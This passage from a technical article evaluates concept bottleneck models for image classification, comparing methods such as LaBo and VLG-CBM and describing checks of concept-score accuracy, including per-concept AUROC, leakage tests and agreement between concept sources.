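The Label-free CBM predicts the class about as well as the model with expert labels on all three tasks, but its concept scores are far less accurate. On CelebA, all three models without expert labels predict gender better than the model with expert labels but predict the concepts much worse. LaBo is the most similar to a PCBM with text concepts, since both apply a class predictor directly to CLIP similarities. Its poor result for bird species is partly due to its backbone, the only one in the comparison not trained on CUB.

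The concept figures are safer to compare with each other than to read as absolute values. The paper describes them as AUROCs, but most are well below 0.5, which would mean that images without a concept usually score higher than images with it. Either that is true of many concepts, or the figures measure something else, such as average precision.

The bird results also show that a good labeler helps. Grounding DINO's labels were accurate on CUB, and the model trained on them had concept scores not far below those of the model trained on expert labels.

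Similar problems arise in bottlenecks that use a sparse autoencoder to find directions in CLIP's embedding space and then name each one. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, 2025) replicated one such method and found that many of the directions active in an image did not match their names. Improving the match slightly reduced accuracy.

### Checks with concept labels

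The most useful check is to label a sample of the task's own images and compute each concept's AUROC. With 50 images that show a concept and 50 that don't, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.09, which is small enough to find the worst vectors. For the skin model, a dermatologist would need to label a few hundred lesions, or fewer if many show several signs.

The same labels allow a stricter test, which is to compute the AUROC within each diagnosis. A score for "blue-whitish veil" with a high AUROC over all lesions may only be detecting malignancy. If it also separates malignant lesions with a veil from malignant lesions without one, it measures something more specific. An AUROC near 0.5 within each diagnosis would mean that the score adds no information about the veil beyond what the diagnosis provides.

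Builders can adapt the fixed rule to real tasks by fitting a class predictor to the true concept labels, then giving it the model's scores, rescaled to the same range as the labels. Real concepts rarely determine the class completely, so the right comparison is between the predictor's accuracy on the scores and its accuracy on the true labels.

Debole and colleagues offer a test for class information that the concepts should not contain:

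1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. Train one linear SVM to predict the class from the true labels of the first $\ell$ concepts, and another from the model's scores for them.
3. Record how far the second SVM's F1 exceeds the first's, counting negative differences as zero.
4. Average over all values of $\ell$, and rescale so that the maximum is 1.

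The concepts least relevant to a class should predict it poorly. If their scores predict it well, those scores carry information beyond the named concepts. On CelebA, the result of this test was 0.41 for the model with expert labels and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. A low value is reassuring only if the model also classifies well. LaBo had 0.01 on CUB, but its F1 for the species there was 0.27.

When a labeler such as CLIP supplies the concept labels, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly its errors correlate with the entries of the embedding. This shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing a labeler. On Elements, Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). The order was reversed for accuracy under the fixed rule, where DINOv3 did best (0.78), followed by CLIP (0.54) and Grounding DINO (0.04).

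### Checks without concept labels

The domain-shift measure takes a few minutes to compute once the embeddings exist, and it is most useful for choosing between sources of concept images. It doesn't apply to text vectors, which have no concept images.

A builder can check either kind of vector by getting a second one for the same concept from another source and correlating the two sets of scores on the task images. The second vector could come from another image collection or a different wording, or it could be a text vector to compare with a CAV. Correlating the scores is better than comparing the vectors themselves, because vectors that look unrelated can rank images the same way. If the two sets of scores for "rock" rank the task images very differently, at least one set is wrong.

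Comparing the photographs in one class that score highest and lowest on a concept also often shows what the score measures, such as sky instead of "blue". Checking one concept at a time avoids the long lists of concepts that people struggled with in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

Two sources can agree because they share a bias. Most photographs of boats in any collection show water, so two vectors for "boat" may both respond to water. Pasting a boat onto a road and a car onto a lake would reveal this, and requires only a cut-out of each object, which a segmentation model can usually provide.
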